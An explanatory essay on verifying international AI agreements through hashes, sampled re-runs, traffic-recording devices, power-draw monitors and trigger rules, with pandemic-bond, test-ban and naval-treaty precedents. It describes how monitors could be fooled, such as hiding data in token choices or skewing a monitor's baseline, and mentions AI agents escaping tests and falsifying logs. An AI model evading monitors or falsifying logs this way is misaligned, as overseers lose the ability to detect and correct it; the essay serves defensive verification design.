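Suppose an American company declares that a site with 100,000 H100s spent a month on a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and on answering customers' questions. Beijing wants to check this, but the company will not show it the model. The scheme below uses a data centre that both sides trust, as proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The scheme also re-runs a sample of the work, as in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and uses devices that record traffic.

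1. The company lists everything the site did, including the code, the data and copies of the weights that it saved during training. It keeps these files and gives Beijing only a hash of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
2. Devices on the site's cables calculate their own hashes of the data passing through, and the company's files must later match them.
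3. Beijing picks random stretches of the training run, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The company learns the choice only after it has handed over its hashes, so it cannot prepare just those stretches.
4. The company brings the files for those stretches to a small data centre that both governments have inspected and now guard. Chips there repeat the calculations and compare the results with the next saved copy.
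5. Only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

The sample can be small. If the run has 10,000 stretches and the company faked 1% of them, re-running 300 would catch at least one fake with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That takes 3% of the original computing, which 3,000 H100s could do in about three weeks. The results also reveal very little, since one yes-or-no result a day for a year comes to 365 bits, while a large model's weights take up trillions.

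In Baker and colleagues' version, the checking state supplies and guards the chips, and the declaring state controls everything that leaves, including staff, cables and radio signals. Harack and colleagues would have both sides build and maintain the facility together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, would not let confidential data leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

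Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips round their results, and the rounding can change with the order of the operations. One reader of the *System overview* objected that exact repetition would require a developer to freeze its whole software system or keep re-testing it. If the checkers accept small differences, a dishonest company has some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct files that pass a re-run of work it never did, so the checkers would need further tests.

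### Leaks in both directions

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the recording device. The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, and neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable that carries hashes to Beijing, so the company gets a copy and can check that nothing else is leaving.

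The device must also stop the company from smuggling out the results of secret work. Internet traffic contains fields with arbitrary values, which could hide a message, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing these numbers alone, each commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. If the company's is 0110 and Beijing's is 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever they differ. The device also releases data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could carry a code.

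The answers sent to customers could leak much more. A model often has several reasonable next words, and a company could encode secret data in its choice among them. Re-running the answers exposes most of this, but small differences in rounding still leave room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte could be sent out in under three days. This is a worst case, which assumes that the site is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published some.

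The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They cite faster systems that do similar jobs, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would monitor only traffic entering or leaving the site, so checking a training run would also require devices on the cables between servers, which they are still studying.

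### From samples to a compute total

Re-running samples confirms that the company did the work it declared. To confirm a total, Beijing also has to know that the company did no other work at the site.

In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The declared training run takes about 56 million of these at 40% utilisation. If answering customers' questions takes another 14 million, the remaining 2 million could be idle time or a hidden run of about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The company passes if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, but the same gap every month could hide a run of that size within four months. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside monitoring suits rules that can tolerate sizeable errors, probably in the early years of an agreement, before algorithms become much more efficient.

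Inspectors could help verify declared figures by measuring the electric current that each chip draws, since training a model and running it (inference) produce different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a test on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and an improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time.

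In a later test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used recordings of one H200's current during permitted work, with no examples of cheating, to build a monitor that flags anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run would set off many sensors together, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

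The monitor's weak point is the original recording of permitted work, which sets its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used for this, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the chips closely while making the original recording.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit that doesn't require access to code. Chips could work in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the rest of the site. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. A group of 128 H100s on its own would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The limit would weaken as developers learn to train over slower connections.

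### Proving which model took the test

The trusted data centre could also protect both sides' secrets during joint testing. The developer would supply its model weights and the rival its test questions, and the chips would run a program that both had read in advance, without either side seeing the other's material. According to Baker and colleagues, UK AISI has piloted confidential evaluations of this sort with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology.

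The developer could still bring a weaker model to the test than the one it uses. To prevent this, the facility would record a hash of the weights it tested. Inspectors would then re-run a random sample of customers' questions on the same weights and compare the answers with those the customers received. If the answers match, the customers are using the tested model. Any further training changes the hash, so the agreement would have to specify which updates need a new test. The check would not reveal a stronger model that the developer used only for its own research, which inspectors would have to find through unaccounted chip-hours.

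Confidential computing, a security feature in some chips, could automate the proof. The chip hides data even from the chip's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran. The main cloud services do not yet offer this for the models they sell. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's service for its Gemini models nor Amazon's Bedrock does. A zero-knowledge proof, which is purely mathematical, would not require trusting a chip, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours.

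### Chips, staff and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement on its own. The layers are the network devices, the sensors with sampled re-runs, security features inside the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

Security features built into chips would give inspectors the clearest view, because each chip could sign a certificate of which code and data produced a model. A chip could also refuse to run without a valid licence. But most advanced AI chips are American designs, and Beijing has little reason to trust an Nvidia chip's certificate about an American company. Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues. The security record is also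 poor. Baker and colleagues cite 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type, and a flaw in the circuits usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

A licensing system would also let whoever issues the licences switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the owner's chips issue the licences while the rival watches. The rival would learn of a violation but could not stop it.

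Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware. In a protected whistleblower programme, employees would see the parts of their company's declaration that concern their work and meet inspectors regularly in person. Regular meetings make it harder for a government to silence an employee unnoticed. Inspectors could also interview staff, asking only questions from an agreed list, and look for contradictions.

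The chance that an insider reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. GPT-4's technical paper lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people it would be 18%, and AI may soon let a company do the work with that few. Both governments would also have to make the major concession of promising not to prosecute employees who tell a rival's inspectors about secret work.

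### Sites that nobody declared

Most of these checks apply to declared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the system. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 30% chance of finding a secret site, the system has about a 30% chance of catching a state that cheats.

Inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. This would work much better for new chips than for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on facilities already under control. Inspectors can still check such facilities if the threshold falls, because they monitor each chip and can have the power cut if doubts remain. Finding hidden sites, which gets harder as they shrink, would still depend largely on satellites,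 supply records and informants.

### How many years away

The three most detailed studies of verification agree that it is possible but that most of the technology is not ready. They are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker and colleagues' paper.

These papers make different assumptions. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder by assuming that training across many small sites works well, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover some of that work. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on both sides, and would let inspectors enter buildings when the technology falls short.

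| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips, with cameras | Almost at once | MIRI's *Summary* (2026) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Separate monitoring devices | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor attached to each existing AI chip | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
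| Rules on computing in data centres | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New security features inside chips | Several years to reach a meaningful share of chips | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. In June 2026, almost a year after the Oxford report, Cankaya and colleagues still had no working device. The 2026 sensor tests each used one chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated confidential computing on AI chips as needing research before governments could rely on it. But nobody has made the serious effort that the Oxford estimates assume. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for devices attached to chips, enough to buy about 140 H100s.

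### How much each indicator would improve

| Indicator | What limited access would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A confirmed total for each declared site, within a margin of error | Runs at secret sites |
| Chip stocks | A confirmed count at declared sites | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Capability evaluation results | Scores for unreleased closed models | Models that hold back, and tests that are too easy |
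| Incident reports | Records that a developer cannot quietly change | Accidents that nobody notices |
| Economic signals | The share of computing that goes to AI research agents | What caused a change in spending or jobs |

Limited access would help most with verifying training compute, because a rival can currently see almost nothing of a particular run. Inspectors could take samples during the run, so the warning would come before the model was finished. Access would also help a great deal with evaluations of closed models, although a low score would still be weak evidence of safety.

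Chip stocks are already fairly visible, so access would add less there than for figures that are harder to observe. Inspectors could check where chips are by having them answer signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 km and cannot be in mainland China. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could use another device near the server to fake the answer while the chip was elsewhere.

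After a break-in, hashes of outgoing traffic would help investigators because the developer would have to produce the original data for the hours around it. This would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the agents falsified logs. Protected whistleblowers could expose some failures inside laboratories. If they raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 10%, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile for the developer would fall from 500 days of lost work to 100.

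Limited access would improve economic signals the least. Inspectors could confirm how many chip-hours a company uses to run AI research agents, but not how much those agents contribute to the research. A trusted data centre could run an agreed rating program on the company's task records and release only the percentage of tasks that AI leads. Both sides would still have to agree on what it means for AI to "lead" a task.

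### Does it have to exist first?

MIRI argues that research on secure evaluations should begin before anyone urgently needs them. The usable margin calculation supports this for new technology. In the earlier data-centre case, the margin was five months with a six-month response. If the response depended on a device that still needed two years of development, responding would take 18 months longer and the margin would be 5 − 18 = −13 months. If finished devices were in storage and took six months to install, the margin would be five months again.

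The claim is weaker for simple methods. American inspectors arrived at the Russian missile factory in 1988 but did not start using their X-ray machine until 1990, so the treaty worked for a time with cruder checks. Inspectors could likewise start counting chips while engineers finished the devices. However, inspectors inside a data centre may learn more than a hash would reveal.

Traffic has to be recorded during a training run, but a government can build the trusted data centre and check the files afterwards. Companies could start storing hashes of their own training files now at little cost. A rival government could later use the hashes to confirm that those files had not changed, though not that the company had listed every run.

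## Combining indicators and declaring a threshold crossed

Even with inspectors and reliable records, every indicator will sometimes give a false alarm or miss a real danger. An agreement can reduce both errors by using several indicators and requiring a certain number of them to cross their thresholds before an obligation takes effect. It also has to specify who decides whether a threshold has been crossed and what happens if one side withholds its data.

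### Any one, all three, or two of three

Suppose an agreement uses three indicators, such as a large new data centre, a high test score and a break-in by an AI agent. Each has a 90% chance of firing in a year when the danger is present and a 10% chance in a year when it is not. The danger is present in 5% of years. As in the earlier example, when a single indicator fires, the danger is present about 32% of the time.

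Assume for now that the indicators err independently, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. If the rule requires at least two of the three to fire, the chance of catching a real danger is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 97.2%

The chance of a false alarm in a safe year is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Out of 1,000 years, 50 contain the danger and produce about 49 correct alarms. The other 950 produce about 27 false alarms, so about 65% of all alarms are correct.

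| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarms in safe years | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 16% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 97% |

Requiring two of three indicators produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers than using a single indicator. Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real dangers.

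The rules are also met at different times. In the earlier examples, a new data centre came 18 months before the danger, a small break-in 12 months before and a high test score 8 months before. If detection, agreement and response take 8 months altogether, a rule that needs any one indicator leaves a margin of 10 months. A rule that needs two of the three leaves 4 months, and a rule that needs all three leaves none, because it must wait for the last indicator.

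Since the data centre and the test score are ten months apart, a rule that only counted crossings in the same quarter would never combine them. Each crossing therefore has to count for some time, perhaps a year. But a longer period gives every indicator more chances to raise a false alarm. An indicator with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each quarter would have a 34% chance of at least one in a year. States could limit the effect of false alarms by agreeing that a crossing stops counting once inspectors have confirmed an innocent explanation.

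### Indicators that fail together

The indicators would not be independent. A boom in ordinary cloud services would raise chip holdings, electricity contracts and capital spending together, even if there were no dangerous project. Some indicators also rely on the same records. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from vendors' revenue, much of which is the same money that cloud companies report as capital spending, so one accounting mistake could distort both. A state that hid a project underground would hide it from several indicators at once.

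Suppose that in 30% of years all three indicators repeat one reading, and in the other 70% they are independent as before. The false-alarm rate for a rule requiring two of the three then rises from 2.8% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.8% ≈ 5%.

| Rule | Alarms that are right if independent | If they share a reading in 30% of years | If they always share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 16% | 19% | 32% |
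| Two of three | 65% | 50% | 32% |
| All three | 97% | 57% | 32% |

The strictest rule loses the most reliability when indicators can share a mistake. It looked almost infallible because three independent mistakes in the same year are very rare, but a single mistake that affects all three indicators is not as rare.

Negotiators should choose indicators whose errors have different causes. A satellite image of a building, a test of published weights and a break-in reported by its victim come from different observers. Training compute, chip stocks and capital spending are closer to one indicator measured three times. Even the first three are not fully independent, since a country that does more with AI will tend to have more sites, more capable models and more accidents.

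Nobody knows the indicators' real error rates or how strongly they are related, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The arithmetic is useful for comparing rules, but not for predicting how often a rule would be right in practice.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show the risk of requiring too many conditions at once. After the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, the Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. In July 2017 it added insurance of up to $425 million, most of it through bonds. If an outbreak met the conditions in the contract, the bondholders would lose some of their money and poor countries would receive it.

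The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- a running total of at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that belong to the Bank's lending arms
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of all reported cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent company, AIR Worldwide

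China had reported more than 250 deaths from Covid-19 by early February 2020, and Iran more than 20 by the end of that month, so the outbreak had apparently met the pandemic bond's conditions on deaths and spread. The bond's 12-week wait lasted until late March. On 9 April, the earliest possible date for a decision, AIR Worldwide reported that the conditions were still not met, according to Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting*.

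The outbreak first met the remaining condition, growth, in the week beginning 31 March, but the calculation also required the following week's data. AIR Worldwide reported on 17 April that every condition had been met, 108 days after the WHO's China office learned of the cases in Wuhan. Ten days later the fund divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and it finished paying by the end of September.

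The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases at the time, or 0.62% of the world total. But Meenan observed in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a widespread crisis had been clear much earlier. The growth test depended on the WHO's case numbers, which were volatile, and he thought the bonds could easily have paid nothing if those numbers had followed a slightly different path.

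Meenan counts seven conditions, all of which had to hold at the same time. If each had a 90% chance of being met in time during a real emergency, and they were independent, the chance of a payout would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. The case counts also depended on how much testing poor countries could afford, so a severe outbreak in a country with few laboratories could produce a low count.

The bonds had also failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, because only a handful of people died across the border. The fund had a smaller cash reserve that a committee of donors could spend at its discretion. This reserve paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the country, and the money arrived within days of the committee's approval.

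Meenan suggests that the designers were strict because each extra condition made a payout less likely, which lowered the premium donors had to pay. In AI negotiations, a government that feared a pause in training would be similarly tempted to keep proposing conditions, each reasonable on its own, until the pause became almost impossible to trigger.

The World Bank did not renew the pandemic insurance when it expired in July 2020. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blamed the complexity of the trigger rather than the idea of a bond, and pointed to successful earthquake bonds in Mexico and Peru. Those bonds pay according to an earthquake's measured size and location, which seismologists know within hours. An AI agreement has no indicator that simple, so it will probably need more than one, but seven conditions that must all be met are too many.

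### A ladder of responses

The fund's two pots of money suggest a better arrangement, in which small responses start easily and large ones require stronger evidence. The right standard of evidence depends on the cost of being wrong. A response is worth making when:

probability that the danger is real > C / (C + L)

A response is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real exceeds C/(C+L), where C is the loss from responding to a false alarm and L is the loss from failing to respond to a real danger. Suppose L is 10 in each case. If C is 1 for exchanging data, the exchange is worthwhile above 1/11, or 9%. An inspection with a C of 5 needs 33%, and a pause in training with a C of 30 needs 75%. If any one indicator is enough to declare the threshold crossed, the declaration is right 16% of the time, which justifies only the data exchange. If two of three indicators are required,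 it is right 65% of the time, which justifies an inspection but not a pause.

| Step | What brings it into force | What the states do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one indicator | Exchange agreed data about the site, model or incident, and hold a meeting of engineers within 14 days | After 90 days, unless another indicator fires |
| 2 | Two of three within a year | Allow inspectors to sample training runs and test the model under limited access | When inspectors confirm an innocent explanation, or after a year |
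| 3 | Two of three, and inspectors then find evidence of danger | Pause training above an agreed size, or delay the model's release | After 90 days, unless the inspectors renew their finding |

Early and ambiguous indicators, such as a new data centre or a large power contract, would usually trigger only step 1. Clearer evidence tends to come later, such as a model breaking out of a test or taking over a practice network in front of witnesses. With the independent indicators above, the states would reach step 1 about once every three years and step 2 about once every 13 years.

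Step 3 could instead require all three indicators, but that would miss 27% of real dangers. If an inspection also had a 90% chance of finding a real danger and a 10% chance of a false finding, requiring two of the three indicators and then an inspection would catch 87%. About 94% of the resulting findings would be right, compared with 97% if all three indicators were required. But the inspection takes time, so inspectors and equipment would have to be ready beforehand.

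The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets two compute thresholds, one for inspection and a higher one for a ban. But both use the same indicator, so a better algorithm that made small runs dangerous would weaken both. Daley also wants consequences to increase gradually, from tougher inspections to the loss of access to the other side's market. Liu Chong's proposal for adjustable response levels could also work this way if the two governments wrote down the levels and their triggers in advance.

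Even step 1 is not completely reversible, because a state can stop sending data but cannot take back what it has already sent. Daley warns that a government has to consider what future AI systems could infer from old records as well as what analysts can learn from them today. The data exchange should therefore cover a short list of figures, such as a site's power use and number of chips, and both sides should delete them after an agreed time, though neither could be sure that the other had done so.

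### The test-ban network

AIR Worldwide decided whether the pandemic bonds should pay by applying a formula to the WHO's figures, and neither the investors nor the donors had a vote. By contrast, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, leaves that judgment to its members. Each government receives the same data from the treaty's monitoring network and draws its own conclusions.

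The CTBTO, based in Vienna, runs the network. Its 307 certified stations and laboratories, out of a planned 337, detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), every member has equal access to all the data, raw and processed, and can ask for the techniques the staff used to analyse them. A member may also use its own national technical means. If it suspects a test, it can ask for clarification and then request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes on a council of 51 states.

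No one can request an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty yet, because the treaty has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states and still lacks it from nine of them, including the United States and China.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

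The CTBTO did not support either account. On 6 February it said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February it added that there had been two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. It said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.

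Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, also thought the evidence inconclusive. The seismic waves were consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station. If it was a nuclear test, the explosion was probably equivalent to tens of tonnes of TNT. A test muffled by a large underground cavity could have been as big as a kilotonne.

Much of this dispute arises because the treaty bans explosions of any size, but the network can reliably identify only those above about 500 tonnes. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it required states to declare every data centre above 1 MW, since satellite images reliably reveal only those above about 10 MW. Negotiators should set the threshold above the smallest size both sides can reliably detect, or else arrange inspections to cover the gap. They should also allow for an inconclusive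 result, because otherwise one government will treat an unclear reading as proof of a violation while the other treats it as proof of compliance.

More sensitive analysis does not necessarily settle the dispute. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's data for 21–23 June 2020. His program searched for signals similar to those of 76 earlier events in the region, which can reveal events about ten times weaker than the usual method can. He found 30 events over those three days, including 12 on the day of the alleged test, while the CTBTO's official bulletin lists only one in the area for the whole period.

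Most of the suspicious events were probably not tests. Twenty happened within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests they came from mining and other industry, and no analyst had yet reviewed the program's results. But if an agreement had used the number of suspicious events as a trigger, the choice of software would have determined whether the trigger was met. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment meant to help it detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Better detection should lower the 500-tonne limit, but it will also pick up many more small events that need explaining.

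Letting each government decide whether a threshold has been crossed spares states from having to accept a foreign body's judgement of their conduct. This arrangement may be acceptable when the result is an accusation, but a trigger requires both states to act on the same conclusion. If Washington declared a crossing and Beijing denied it, the obligation would exist for only one of them.

### When Japan refused to answer

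The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had rules for a rival that supplied no data. The United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. They also sent one another their building plans each year and the details of each ship at least four months before starting work on it. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and did not sign.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other signatory of the 1922 naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose without further negotiation.

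Another provision, the "escalator clause", covered ships. If a country outside the treaty built a battleship above the limits, any member could exceed them as far as its own security required. It first had to tell the other members how far it wanted to go and why, then consult them for up to three months to keep the increase small. This clause loosened a limit, whereas a trigger in an AI agreement would tighten one.

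British foreign secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that by early 1938 there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building larger ships (Hansard, 1938). One member of Parliament mentioned 43,000 tons. In 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo had considered 50,000 tons possible, according to a telegram published by the US State Department.

On 5 February the three governments asked Japan for information and assurances. Britain wanted a reply by 20 February and warned that if none came, or if the reply lacked the assurances, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits (Manawatu Standard, *Text of Notes*, 1938). According to Hansard, Japan answered on 12 February that it could not give the assurances and declined to discuss future limits.

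The United States and Britain treated this refusal as a reason to invoke the clause. France said it would not do so unless another European power exceeded the 35,000-ton limit, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. But on 30 June it joined the other two in raising the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would keep its own battleships to 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard.

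Britain's assumption was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the British note. The ship had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons and 18-inch guns, so it far exceeded even the new limit. Japan's silence had been good evidence that it was breaking the old limit but did not show by how much.

A state can also have an innocent reason to refuse. According to Papers Past, Japan explained its refusal by saying that a country with a weaker navy needed to keep its plans secret. Japan was using this argument to hide the *Yamato*, but the argument is not absurd. China could make a similar one about its chip stock, since an honest count might reveal how far behind it is or where its smuggled chips came from.

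How much a refusal proves depends on the evidence already available. Suppose that a state over the threshold would refuse to share data 80% of the time, and a state below it 20% of the time. If the danger was 5% likely beforehand, a refusal raises it only to about 17%:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

If two of three indicators had already fired, the probability of the danger would be about 65%, and a refusal would raise it to about 88%. A refusal alone therefore justifies a consultation, but a refusal after other indicators have fired is serious evidence of the danger.

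An agreement could count a withheld indicator as one that has fired. Suppose the rule requires two of three indicators to fire, and a state withholds one reading. If the missing reading counts as no alarm, both of the others have to fire, and the chance of catching a real danger falls from 97% to 81%, so a cheat would gain by refusing. If it counts as an alarm, only one of the others has to fire, and the chance rises to 99%. An honest state would then have a good reason to share the reading, because withholding it would raise the risk of a false alarm from 2.8% to 19%.

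Counting missing data against a state gives its rival an incentive to ask for things the state could never reveal, such as the layout of a military data centre. Missing data should therefore count only if it is on a list agreed in advance. The rule also has to distinguish a refusal to share data from an equipment fault. If a monitoring station breaks down, the test-ban treaty lets the CTBTO arrange temporary cover for up to a year, with the consent of the states directly affected. An AI agreement could similarly give a state 30 days to repair a broken sensor or offer another source before the missing reading counted against it.

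The naval powers' response was also limited because Japan was outside the treaty. They could not place any obligation on Japan and could only release themselves from their own. As a result, all sides built larger battleships. An agreement on AI would work better if withholding data triggered inspections, since letting the other side train larger models in response would reward whichever government wanted a race.

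### A procedure for declaring a crossing

Negotiators can make most of the difficult choices before anyone knows which side those choices will favour. They have to settle the data sources, the method, the deadline for objections and what happens if the two sides still disagree.

Both governments should receive the same raw data at the same time, as the members of the test-ban treaty do. A government should be able to request a consultation based on secret intelligence, but only shared data should trigger inspections or a pause. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic readings, and China could hardly rebut evidence it had not seen.

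The two governments should agree on one program for turning the data into a reading, and each should run its own copy. They could update it once a year, but they should not apply a new version to old readings, or every improvement would reopen settled cases, as Kitov's analysis did for 2020. The program also needs to be tested before it is used. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the test-ban treaty later used. There would not be two decades for AI, so he suggests short trials, which could start unofficially. The two sides could, for instance, run the program on all the data centres that opened in 2025 and see where their results differ.

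*A deadline for objections.* A possible timetable for steps 1 and 2 would be:

1. On day 0, both governments receive the data.
2. By day 7, each has run the program and sent its result to the other.
3. By day 21, either can object, but only on the grounds that the data were faulty or the program was run incorrectly. An argument that the reading is harmless belongs in the consultation.
4. On day 30, the obligation takes effect.

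This would reduce the agreement time to one month. In the data-centre example, where the governments needed three months to accept a measurement, the usable margin would rise from five months to seven: 18 − (4 + 1 + 6) = 7. The naval powers took almost five months from asking Japan for information to agreeing a new limit. That was tolerable for battleships, which took years to build, but AI's time horizon has recently been doubling faster than that, roughly every four months.

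Daley imagines a technical secretariat that both countries would govern, and Scher and colleagues would give the final say to an executive council with the United States and China as its first members. Two members can easily deadlock, so the agreement needs a default. If a crossing counts only when both agree, the state that faces the obligation has a veto, but if it counts unless both agree to set it aside, the state that wants the obligation has the advantage.

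World trade law has used both defaults. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Since then, a World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. This worked fairly well until the United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to that body. An AI agreement with a similar default would also need a rule for vacancies. For instance, the program's reading could stand if a government has not appointed its experts by the deadline.

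Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let software and a deadline automatically stop its most important AI projects. Data exchange and inspections could therefore begin by default, while each government's leaders would make the final decision on a pause. They would have 30 days after the inspectors' finding to accept it or refuse with written reasons, and no answer would count as a refusal.
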